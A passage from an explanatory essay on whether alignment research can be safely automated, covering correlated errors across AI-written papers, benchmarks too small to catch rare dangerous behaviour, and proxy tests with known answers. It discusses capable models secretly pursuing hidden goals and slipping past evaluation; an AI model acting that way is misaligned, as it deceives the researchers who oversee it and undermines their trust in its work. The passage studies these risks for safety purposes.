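Carlsmith gives two reasons why the remedy might come too late. Companies might automate capabilities research first, because it benefits them soonest, and not turn to fields that are harder to evaluate until AI progress is already very fast. They might also skip the evaluation problem by training models on tasks with clear scores until the models are good at everything else. The resulting models might be powerful enough to pursue hidden goals, which would make their research much harder to trust.

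### The outcome that nobody can test safely

The strongest reply is that a disappointing training run at the end of the process can expose a shared error in capabilities research, but the corresponding test for alignment would be to deploy a very capable system that might be misaligned and see what it does. As Griffin puts it, researchers cannot run this experiment, observe the catastrophe and then update the weights.

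In alignment research, people therefore have to find shared errors before the test that would expose them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by an AI agent, each with evidence that the agent's successor is not secretly pursuing a hidden goal. The combined evidence would be strong if the papers were independent, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, they are worth little more than one. In practice nobody would know how correlated the papers' errors were. If the correlation were 0.77, the formula for correlated agents would make the ten papers worth about 1.3 independent ones, and someone who treated them as ten would be far too confident.

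Benchmarks are also bad at detecting the rare failures that matter most in alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which aims to raise average scores, with alignment research, which has to prevent the worst cases. The alignment benchmarks in Anthropic's project had about 200 questions on average. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 similar situations, a test of that size would miss it 98% of the time. A mistake that rare hardly matters to a researcher trying to raise a model's average score on mathematics problems.

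*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that only this last step is unusually hard to check. Other researchers can judge whether an alignment paper is technically correct, or whether a tool works under its stated assumptions, about as well as they can in other fields. Training an automated researcher on the final outcome is also impossible in most other fields, since a company cannot wait to learn whether a drug cures Alzheimer's disease before it updates a model. This is a good argument that alignment research is no harder to automate than medical research, but it does not help anyone decide whether to deploy a system. Medical researchers can eventually run a clinical trial with a limited number of patients, and alignment researchers may have no equivalent.

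Griffin therefore thinks that much depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and reasonably direct feedback. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. suggest looking for substitutes among problems with known answers. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties could use the model to reach the same results. If they could, this would be evidence that people can get reliable research from an AI system in a field they cannot judge themselves. The test is safe because string theorists know the answers, but for the same reason it provides less evidence about systems whose research no human expert can check.
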